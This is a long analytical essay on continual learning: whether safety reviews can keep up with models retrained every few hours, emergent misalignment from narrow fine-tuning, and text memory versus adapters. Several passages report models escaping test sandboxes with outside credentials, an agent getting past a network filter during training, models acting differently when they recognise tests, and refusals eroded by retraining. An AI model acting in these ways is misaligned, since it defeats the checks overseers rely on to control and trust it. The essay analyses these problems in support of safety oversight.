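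It is also unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, but both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be worse affected. That is discouraging for frontier models, which are at least that large. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in all four of its models after training on each of three narrow datasets. Some of this disagreement may come from measurement, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the rates measured on the same answers. A developer that wants to block bad updates automatically would have to choose a judge and a threshold, and couldn't take either from the published research with much confidence.

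The known remedies are fairly easy to apply. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mostly mastered the new task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. For closed models, where customers can't inspect intermediate checkpoints, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. Preventing the problem earlier seems harder. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models that had seen more examples of well-behaved AI during their original training behaved better at first but were no more resistant to the narrow training.

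Early stopping may protect against misalignment better in a single training run than across a long series of them. If a company's adapter trains every night on the same narrow kind of work, the total training can pass the point where misalignment begins, even if each run is short.

Developers may become able to predict where the damage will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds for large models, developers could identify the questions most at risk and test those after every update.

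### What a full review contains

The review of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22, 2026, is a recent example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the model's ability to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, its ability to speed up AI research, and the risk that it pursues harmful aims. It also reports how the model responds to harmful requests in single questions and long conversations, and how it behaves as an agent with access to a computer.

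Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could help with known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, that it had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development at the company, and that the risk of catastrophic misalignment was low. The smaller findings are more relevant to frequent updates. Compared with Opus 5, the model did better in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Of the models tested as agents, it was the most willing to help with legitimate security work, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Even a careful, planned upgrade can evidently improve some parts of a model's safety behaviour while worsening others, and there is no reason to expect small updates to avoid this.

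Much of this testing is already automatic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and alignment tests broadened to include impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran the later Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). The model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, so this behaviour can change considerably between neighbouring versions.

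The slower parts of a safety review involve people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes two of the exercises that Anthropic used to judge biological and chemical risk. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. Recruiting experts, running such an exercise and grading the reports take far longer than five hours, however fast the model is.

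Someone then has to decide what the evidence means. According to Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's decision on that model in February 2026 passed from an evaluation team to a second team that criticised its findings, then to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and finally to the chief executive. He complains that the thresholds are now a matter of "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without saying in advance which results would cross them. If he is right, this part of the review can't be automated at present, because a program would need a pass mark set in advance.

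### How long outside evaluators get

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API for ten business days. It used five tasks and assessed only whether the model might accelerate AI research, not its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. Ten business days is about two weeks, long enough for a developer on Cursor's schedule to release roughly 65 more versions.

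Written arguments take longer to check. Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work is dated February 11. METR (2026) received a revised version on March 3 and published its review on March 12. A five-hour retraining cycle could run about 140 times in the 29 days between the report and the review.

More staff could shorten some of this, but the measurements are becoming harder to make. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Capable models also need longer and harder test tasks, which take time to run even when no person is involved.

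| Part of the review | Recent example | Feasible for every five-hour update? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated behaviour tests | thousands of scenarios for Opus 5.5 | yes |
| Sandbox escape tests | over 1,800 scenarios for Mythos 5.2 | yes, or a sample of them |
| Exercises with experts | tasks of up to 16 hours for Mythos 5.2 | no |
| Outside capability tests | ten business days for Opus 5.5 | no |
| Outside review of a risk report | 29 days for Opus 4.6 | no |

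### When an update counts as a new model

Developers don't repeat the full review for every change. Their safety frameworks once set numerical thresholds for repeating it, mostly based on effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Later versions rely more on judgement.

| Framework | Earlier trigger for a new evaluation | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
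| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | version 3 (2026): periodic Risk Reports, with less new work for models that don't advance the frontier |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | every doubling of effective compute (2023) | new systems that might reach a capability threshold, and small updates with unexpectedly large gains (2025) |
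| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance (2025) |

Frequent small updates would rarely have set off the compute triggers. Suppose a model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens and is updated every five hours on another 5 billion. A year of updates would add about 9 trillion tokens, so total training would take more than five years to reach four times the original amount. Anthropic's six-month limit would have applied long before that, after about 875 updates.

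The newer rules also allow for routine updating, because they depend mainly on whether a model has become more capable. Anthropic already uses this criterion to shorten its review of full releases. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model, then Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic therefore wrote no new Risk Report and skipped some of the manual tests. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Fable 5.

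This is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, since a weaker model probably can't help design a new pathogen if a stronger one can't. But comparing capabilities reveals little about how the model behaves. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca taught GPT-3.5 Turbo nothing dangerous but still made it several times more likely to help with harmful requests. A capability trigger would have missed that update. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closer to covering this case, because it also considers whether a change in how a model is deployed has made an earlier safety report inapplicable. California's frontier AI law similarly requires a public report on any "substantially modified" frontier model, but it is unclear when many small updates together count as a substantial modification.

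The frameworks don't forbid updating a model every five hours, but a developer could comply with them and still miss a loss of safety training.

### Release pace

Reviews already have to keep up with fairly frequent releases. Sullivan (2026), in the magazine Fast Company, calculated that Anthropic's flagship releases were 46 days apart in the first half of 2026 and 26 days apart in the second half up to late September. A five-hour cycle could run about 125 times in 26 days.

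The figure somewhat overstates the change. Sullivan points out that many releases are cheaper or specialised versions of earlier models, and that the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed. OpenAI's releases slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. NDTV's *Anthropic Launches New Models Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic then announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, which was 48 days after Opus 5.5.

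Still, a two-week outside test takes up a large part of a 26-day interval, and developers seem to cope by reusing evidence from one model to the next. They also don't always give outsiders the final weights. METR tested an earlier version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic described as stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing an earlier version is a sensible way to save time when that version is more capable, but it means that the developer, not the outside evaluator, vouches for the similarity between the two.

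### The argument that evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the general case against reviewing a single snapshot of a model. A government institute can test a model and write a useful report because people use the same model it tested. If the model learns from its users, it soon differs from the tested version, and the report no longer describes it.

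The essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. It learns about exploits from security researchers who have legitimate reasons to discuss them, so it gains dangerous knowledge that nobody planned to give it. Users also push back when it refuses, often with good reason, and it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more carefully during one.

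The second of these risks seems the most immediate for a loop like Composer's. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers caused less forgetting in small-model experiments, so it might damage refusals less than training on Alpaca did. But a user who gets a refusal is likely to be dissatisfied, and a reward based on satisfaction penalizes the refusal. This trains the model not to refuse, even if it causes no forgetting.

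The essay's claim that continual learning leaves no natural boundary between versions is less convincing. That would be true of a model that changed after every conversation, but Cursor's shared checkpoints each stayed fixed for hours, so an evaluator could ask for a copy. The copy would, however, be out of date before the evaluator finished testing it, so the evaluator needs a way to carry findings over from one version to the next.

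The essay suggests several safeguards, including limits on how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, detailed logs of what it has learned, a separation between stable and changing parts, and continuous certification. It says none of them is fully developed.

### Approving the process

A reviewer could approve the procedure that produces the updates and then let the developer run it many times. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows makers of AI-based medical devices to submit a plan for future changes, and once it has authorised the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for a language model might fix the data sources, the training method, the largest permitted change and the tests each version must pass.

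In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For routine updates, this argument would have to cover every checkpoint the training run might produce, including those trained on data nobody has seen yet.

Parts of such an argument already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several models and includes claims about how they were trained, one of which is that the training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. This is a cautious claim about a small number of models, and a developer would presumably want something stronger before letting a process run 1,750 times a year without a full review.

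Approving the retraining process can't be enough, because its results depend on how users react. Cursor's process for retraining Composer stayed the same while the model learned to ask questions instead of editing code. An approved plan would therefore also need tests of the results and a rule for stopping when they look wrong.

For personal adapters, there may be no alternative, because nobody can write or read a separate safety report for each of a million users. A provider could test an organisation's adapter individually but could hardly give it to METR for two weeks of evaluation.

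### Limiting what an update can change

A limit on the KL divergence between the reviewed model and the current one, which a provider could also use to control forgetting, would make findings easier to carry over. It matters a great deal which prompts the provider uses to measure it. Suppose each answer is either fully harmful or not. Training on Alpaca raised the harmful share from 5.5% to 31.8%, so the divergence on those requests was at least

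0.945 · log(0.945 / 0.682) + 0.055 · log(0.055 / 0.318) ≈ 0.21

That is a clear warning, but if only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, these requests add just 0.0002 to the average divergence over normal traffic, and nobody would notice. The provider therefore has to measure divergence on harmful requests separately. Even then, it would miss a hidden trigger unless the test happened to include it.

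Keeping some safeguards outside the model is probably the most practical form of separation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a conversation monitor, action against users who break the rules, and access restrictions. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with stricter safeguards on Fable. When Fable's classifiers block a request, a different model answers it. Retraining the main model doesn't alter these classifiers, so they would still recognise a request for an exploit even if the main model's own refusals had weakened.

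Safety classifiers depend to some extent on the model. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of its capabilities, and a model that gained such capabilities gradually might need a wider margin too. Classifiers for cyber and biology requests also don't stop an agent from overstepping its instructions during a harmless task.

An adapter offers less separation than it seems to, because it can override a refusal that the unchanged base model would have given.

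The Oxford essay suggests that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could eventually provide a better check. If researchers knew which internal features produced refusals, they could check after each update that those features still worked, perhaps before the model's behaviour visibly changed. According to the essay, current methods assume a fixed model, and nobody has mature tools for tracking such features through training.

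### Automated audits for every version

Running the automatic part of a review on every update looks affordable for a shared model. Suppose an audit has 3,000 scenarios and the model writes 50,000 tokens in each. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Opus 4.6, each audit would cost $3,750, or $6.6 million a year with an update every five hours. The models that play the users and grade the results might double or triple that, which a large provider could still afford. It could also run a sample of the scenarios on most versions and all of them once a day.

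I would worry more about whether the results can be trusted.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Frequent updates could make the problem worse even if no test transcripts enter the training data. A developer that keeps only the versions that pass the audit will also keep any that behave well only when they recognise a test. This selection would have little effect if it happened a few times a year, but it might matter at 1,750 times a year. Changing the scenarios regularly and comparing audit results with monitoring of real use would help reveal whether models behave differently when tested.

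### What the 2026 incidents and pauses change

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures.

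The harm happened during testing, before a release review would normally have finished. Training carries a similar risk when the model can use tools. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. A review of the finished checkpoint comes too late to prevent this kind of accident, so a developer that trains continuously also has to monitor the training as it runs.

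OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI also paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models where they had access to tools. A similar pause would probably stop a loop like Composer's, because it trains a model to use tools.

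A model that updates every five hours would miss about 67 updates in two weeks without training. Users would keep the last approved version, and their reactions to it would remain valid training data because its weights hadn't changed. This interruption is tolerable for a shared model, as long as nobody depends on the next update to fix something urgent.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship release, when the model proved worse than its predecessor at respecting users' limits. A developer that rejected one five-hour update would lose almost nothing by comparison, so it would have little commercial reason to dispute a failed test. But if updates failed the same test every day, the developer would have to stop learning from users or loosen the test.

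## Memory kept as text: the cheaper alternative, and what forecasters expect

An assistant that saves what it learns as text keeps the same weights that its developer tested and reviewed. Nearly every assistant that seems to learn from its users works this way, and OpenAI cited the low cost of prompting when it closed its fine-tuning service.

### How an assistant remembers without new weights

The simplest way to keep information available to a model is to leave it in the context window, the text the model can process at once. Long windows have become cheap. Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, has a million-token window and costs $0.10 per million input tokens, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). But the next session starts with an empty window, so the product has to save anything worth keeping.

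Most products save memory as notes and add the relevant ones to later prompts. According to *Route to Remember* (2026), a program usually picks out the key points of a conversation and stores them as short statements. Searching these statements for each new question delays the answer a little.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay in favour of text memory, suggests keeping short notes in the prompt permanently and longer documentation on disk, where the model can open it when needed. A short note might record that a company wants replies in German, or which folder holds its manuals. When a long task has nearly filled the context window, the model similarly writes a summary of the work so far and continues from that.

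Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper. The server keeps the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. The match has to be exact, because the stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If the product changes the first line of a user's notes, the server must process all the notes again.

### What text costs next to an adapter

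One Qwen3-30B-A3B adapter takes up as much memory as the KV cache for about 70,000 tokens (6.18 GB ÷ 0.09 GB × 1,024), which is about as much text as a short novel. The table gives the same calculation for all six models in *InfiniLoRA*.

| Model | KV cache per 1,024 tokens (GB) | One rank-64 adapter (GB) | Text that fits in the same memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1,300 tokens |
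| Qwen3-32B | 0.25 | 0.70 | 2,900 tokens |
| Llama3-70B | 0.31 | 1.05 | 3,500 tokens |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.16 | 1.69 | 11,000 tokens |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.05 | 1.58 | 32,000 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.09 | 6.18 | 70,000 tokens |

On the dense models, an adapter takes no more room than a few pages of notes. Text looks much better than an adapter on the mixture-of-experts models, but this comparison depends heavily on the adapter's rank. With rank 8 on each expert instead of 64, the Qwen3-30B-A3B adapter would take the room of only about 8,800 tokens.

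Notes held in the KV cache slow generation more than an adapter of the same size, because the GPU reads the whole cache to produce each token but only the parts of the adapter that belong to the experts in use. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, so the GPU reads about 0.4 GB of the adapter, compared with all 6.18 GB of the notes. Long contexts also leave GPU memory for fewer simultaneous users. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects together on a single H100 GPU, where the peak throughput of Llama 8B fell 77-fold as the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

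An adapter also takes up memory only once per machine, however many sessions use it. A server can share cached notes the same way if every session begins with exactly the same text. But if a search picks different notes for each session, each session needs its own cache.

Text costs far less to store than the adapter while the user is inactive. Seventy thousand tokens take up about 300 KB on disk, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the adapter's size, and the server can rebuild the cache from them when the user returns.

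Whether notes cost less than nightly training depends on their length. Suppose a user opens ten sessions a day and the model reads the notes once in each. At Tinker's price for Inkling ($1.87 per million input tokens), 70,000 tokens of notes would cost $478 a year, or $96 if the server always had them cached at an 80% discount. A 2,000-token file would cost $14 a year, or $3 with caching. Training an adapter every night would cost about $18 a year at the prices used earlier, before any testing.

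Smaller models reduce the bill further. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* gives the input price of Claude Haiku 5.5 as 10 or 50 cents per million tokens, depending on prompt length. At those rates, the 70,000 tokens would cost $26 or $128 a year without caching.

Notes are therefore cheaper while they stay short, and a couple of thousand tokens is probably enough for most people's preferences. An organisation with a large body of material that every session needs has more reason to look for a denser way to store it than text.

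### Cartridges, a trained substitute for long text

Eyuboglu and colleagues developed a method that falls between storing text and changing the model's weights. They freeze the model and train a small KV cache, which they call a cartridge, to stand in for a much longer text. Cartridges don't need the special software that adapters require, because the server loads them like any other cached prompt.

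Their first attempt trained the cache to predict the text word for word. The cache memorised it almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model then did badly on questions that required more than recitation. In Self-Study, the method that worked, the model reads a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens, writes a question about it and answers the question. Training then adjusts the cache until the model, with only the cache, gives each next token about the same probability as it did with the passage in view. This is close to the self-distillation method in the forgetting experiments, except that the weights don't change.

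In tests on documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges matched the quality of keeping the text in the prompt, with 38.6 times less memory and 26.4 times the throughput. If that compression carried over to Qwen3-30B-A3B, 70,000 tokens of notes would need 0.16 GB instead of 6.18 GB.

Cartridges also harmed the model's other abilities less than LoRA adapters trained for the same purpose. As the adapters grew from 0.15 GB to 1.06 GB, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7 to 45.3. With cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3.

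The main drawback of a cartridge is the cost of making it. For Llama 8B, a good one took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or four GPU-hours. At $4 per GPU-hour that is $16, which is fine for a manual that hundreds of people consult but expensive for one person's notes if they change every day.

Combining cartridges is harder than it first seemed. Eyuboglu and colleagues could join two separately trained cartridges without further training. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, made one for each of 20 patients and loaded them all at once. Accuracy was 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge but fell to 26.0% with all 20, below the 37.5% the model scored with no records. Training the cartridges together, so that the model learned to ignore the irrelevant ones, raised accuracy with all 20 to 77.8%.

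How far a text can be compressed depends on its content. Compared with using the full text, 100-fold compression reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 77.3% on the clinical records and from 66.8% to 23.0% on company earnings reports full of tables. A single cartridge for a whole collection needs retraining whenever one document changes, and like an adapter, it works only with the base model it was trained on. But it's easier to replace than an adapter that learned from users' reactions, because the owner still has the documents.

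### The case for each side

Information is easy to remove from notes. If a user asks a company to forget their address, the company only has to delete the sentence that contains it, provided no summary has copied it. To remove the address from an adapter, the company would probably have to retrain the adapter without it.

Notes also remain usable when the base model changes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives an example of a model with a million-token window, half of it reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. The essay suggests that by then a better model will be available, which can compress the old notes and carry on. These numbers are invented, and 1,000 tokens per task is deliberately high. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

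The essay concedes that notes don't make the model more intelligent and leaves that to the next generation of models. It argues against giving each user personal weights because doing so would prevent batching and require retraining for each new model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the best-known advocate of the other view. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, begins with the argument against his own view. Employers often say that new staff need six months to become useful, and perhaps a model could hold those six months in its context window. That depends on the job. Exchanging 10,000 tokens a day with an assistant adds up to 1.8 million in six months, about the size of the longest windows, but a coding agent that processes ten million tokens a day would fill a million-token window in less than three hours.

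Patel replies that a store of experience can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. He thinks people learn by compressing their experience, and that this compression helps them generalise. In another monologue, he imagines a series of beginners who each get one try at the saxophone and leave notes for the next. Written instructions can't replace practice there. But the comparison understates the abilities of language models, which already have the skills for most office tasks and mainly lack facts about the particular workplace.

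In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to an earlier example of Patel's. Patel had found that a model became a useful co-writer partway through an essay, once he rewrote several of its paragraphs, but lost this understanding of his style by the next session. Mowshowitz calls that a "Skill Issue" and thinks Patel could get much better results by putting more work into his tools.

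Patel also argues that developers waste their best data. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a developer's computing power goes to serving users, which does nothing to improve the model even though deployment reveals its real mistakes. A model can practise coding thousands of times in identical simulations, but it can't practise running a business or winning a court case that way, so it has to learn such things from a small amount of real experience.

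This is a good argument for shared updates, since one customer's notes don't help the others. But "waste" is too strong, because developers can use usage data to train their next model, as Cursor says it did for Grok 4.5. And when Cursor fed users' reactions straight back into Composer 1.5, people kept only about 2% more of its edits. Coding is easy to simulate, however, so live experience may help more in the fields Patel has in mind.

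Some researchers take his side. Jessy Lin, who led the experiment with a thousand trivia facts, and Dan Biderman, who led the 2024 study of LoRA, now run a company called Engram. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin says that models' usefulness is limited more by how well they understand new contexts than by raw intelligence, and that Engram aims to build this understanding into the weights.

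Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues more narrowly that the cost of continual learning grows with the generality of the model, and that keeping a narrow model up to date is already routine engineering. Baseten hosts customised models, so it has an interest in the matter. The unsolved case is a model that, like an employee, is given an instruction once and has to follow it from then on. This case favours text, because a note can record an instruction given once, whereas Tan and colleagues' adapters had to be trained on a number many times to retain most of it.

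### Tests on the same material

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and UC San Diego, provides the most direct comparison. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings. The tasks were to fix bugs in one code repository, organise files through a set of apps, take measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correct queries to one financial database. Tasks within a setting were similar, so experience with early ones could help with later ones.

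The model attempted each task 16 times, and those attempts counted towards its score before it could learn from them. It then learned from them through text, weights or both. The text version put transcripts and results of earlier attempts in the prompt. The weight versions trained a rank-32 adapter, either by reinforcement learning (GRPO) or by a form of self-distillation in which the teacher was given a successful attempt or the feedback. The table gives average success rates, using the best of four ways of choosing which transcripts to keep.

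| | Without transcripts | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Self-distillation | 27.1% | 49.0% |

Text alone helped more than twice as much as reinforcement learning alone. Adding reinforcement learning to the best text method gained another 2.2 points, little more than the margin of error, though it raised the average for all four text methods.

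Transcripts and reinforcement learning seem to teach the model different things. With transcripts to consult, the model stopped looking up how the apps worked because the transcripts already contained that information. But it also increasingly submitted database corrections without running a single query first. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking but not the unnecessary lookups. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning stores almost no facts but can change habits.

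The test favours text in one respect, because each run had only 21 to 44 tasks, so the adapter had little time to learn. In the longest run, on the financial database, reinforcement learning alone scored 33.1% and the best text method 32.7%. A real deployment might last for thousands of tasks and produce far more transcripts than any context window could hold. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an experiment on following instructions under adversarial conditions, in which weight updates did better than text.

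*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is less favourable to text. The researchers, mostly at UC Berkeley, taught Qwen3-8B to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. One method, which rewrote the model's instructions after each attempt, raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. Of the eight methods, only a version of self-distillation that changed the weights finished with all three skills at or above their starting level. Cartridges showed no steady improvement, so they seem better suited to storing documents than to teaching skills.

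I think the finance score collapsed more because of how the method handled its text than because it used text. The method carried a single set of instructions from one subject to the next and kept rewriting it. A product could save separate instructions for finance and load them whenever a finance question came up.

Text memory can degrade when a model rewrites it, though. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found, in experiments that included GPT-5.4, that an agent could get worse at the same problems its notes came from. The model lumped unrelated episodes together and drew lessons that were too broad, and each rewrite built on the errors of the last. Forgetting accumulates in much the same way over many weight updates, and the remedy may be similar. A product that keeps the original transcripts can discard bad notes and write them again.

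Keeping plain transcripts may be the better policy from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that frontier models did better with their unedited history in the prompt than with systems designed to manage memory. However, the models still often failed to reuse what they had learned.

Patel's claim that compression helps a model generalise has mixed support. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models the same information in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that they often applied it more flexibly when it was in the prompt. The gap narrowed when the fine-tuning data also included conclusions the model had drawn from the information in its prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on artificial languages with exact grammars. Fine-tuning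 did better on strings like those in the training data, and the two methods did equally well on unfamiliar ones. Neither result suggests that storing information in the weights automatically deepens understanding.

Text currently looks like the better choice for storing facts about a user or workplace. The case for changing weights is stronger for habits and skills that improve with practice. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* concludes that an adapter is rarely enough by itself and works best alongside retrieval and text in the prompt.

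### What forecasters meant, and how they have done

Forecasts about continual learning are hard to compare because people define the term differently. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey, notes that the term used to mean training a model's parameters on one task after another. The survey also counts improvements in the software around the model, which would include the notes the model keeps. By that definition, continual learning already exists in a modest form.

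Most of the forecasts in the table come from Transformer's article of January 2026.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What they meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | no solution within the next few years | learning on the job, as human workers do |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | August 2025 | easier than it seems, no date | not defined |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly OpenAI | 2025 | about a decade | one of several abilities an AI needs to do a worker's whole job |
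| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | a major bottleneck, no date | connected with generalising as well as people do |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | by January 2026 | solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | not defined |

*Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026) summarises Karpathy's decade as the time needed for AI to do everything a worker can do, including using a computer, though it is often taken as a forecast for continual learning alone. Karpathy based it on some 15 years of watching other people's predictions, and told Patel that the problems were solvable but difficult and that "it just feels like a decade to me". According to Transformer, he thought continual learning was only three to five big papers away.

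Sutskever raised a more basic concern, telling Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If that is the obstacle, updating the weights more often won't remove it, because the model would still learn too little from each experience.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected "actual AGI" within a decade or two, by which he meant billions of humanlike intelligences that can copy and merge what they learn. Merging would presumably require changes to shared weights, or at least a very good shared library of notes.

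Amodei's remark is the hardest to judge. He gave no date, and he may have had in mind a solution that doesn't update weights, since *Prosaic Continual Learning* says he described the text approach on Patel's podcast.

Only Douglas's forecast falls due in 2026. Developers released many products late in the year, including several meant to work alongside people for long periods. OpenAI's "dots" are always-on assistants that can use several of a customer's computers, as ETV Bharat reported in November. International Business Times describes a Google workplace agent that uses stored skills and connects to a company's own systems. Meta launched new frontier models for agents and Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*. None of these reports mentions a model whose weights change as people use it, and no major developer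 seems to have announced one between October and early December.

If Douglas meant a general assistant whose weights update through use, his forecast has almost certainly failed, at least in public, though a developer could have a working method that it hasn't released. If he meant agents that improve with experience by any method, he has a better case, because Mirtaheri and colleagues raised a small model's success rate from 29% to 49% using only old transcripts. "Satisfying" would still be generous, because the frontier models that Asawa and colleagues tested often failed to reuse what they had learned.

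Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a stricter standard. He told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. No public system comes close to all three.

Others doubted from the start that continual learning mattered much. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that scaling existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz thought that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. The rapid progress of models with fixed weights in 2026 supports both views so far.

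Anthropic's plans have moved towards longer gaps between models. In December, InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reported that the company had postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its safety and control systems. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day period after training in which it won't use a new model to speed up further development. Amodei asked the US government to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations. In the example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the space for notes ran out after 50 days. If the government required such pauses, users who filled the space that quickly would have to compress their notes before a better model was available to do it for them.
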